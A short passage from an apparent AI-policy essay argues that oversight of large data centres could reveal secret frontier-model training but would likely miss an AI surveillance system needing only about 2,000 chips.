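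Oversight of large data centres seems a natural third measure, since both training and deployment need chips. It would show a regulator how much of a country's computing depends on one provider, and it could reveal a secret attempt to train a frontier model. It would be much less useful against surveillance. At the speed assumed above for a rented chip, the system that reads 10,000 tokens a day about each person in the EU would need only about 2,000 chips. Leading developers train their models on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, so a rule designed to detect computing on that scale would probably miss the surveillance system.
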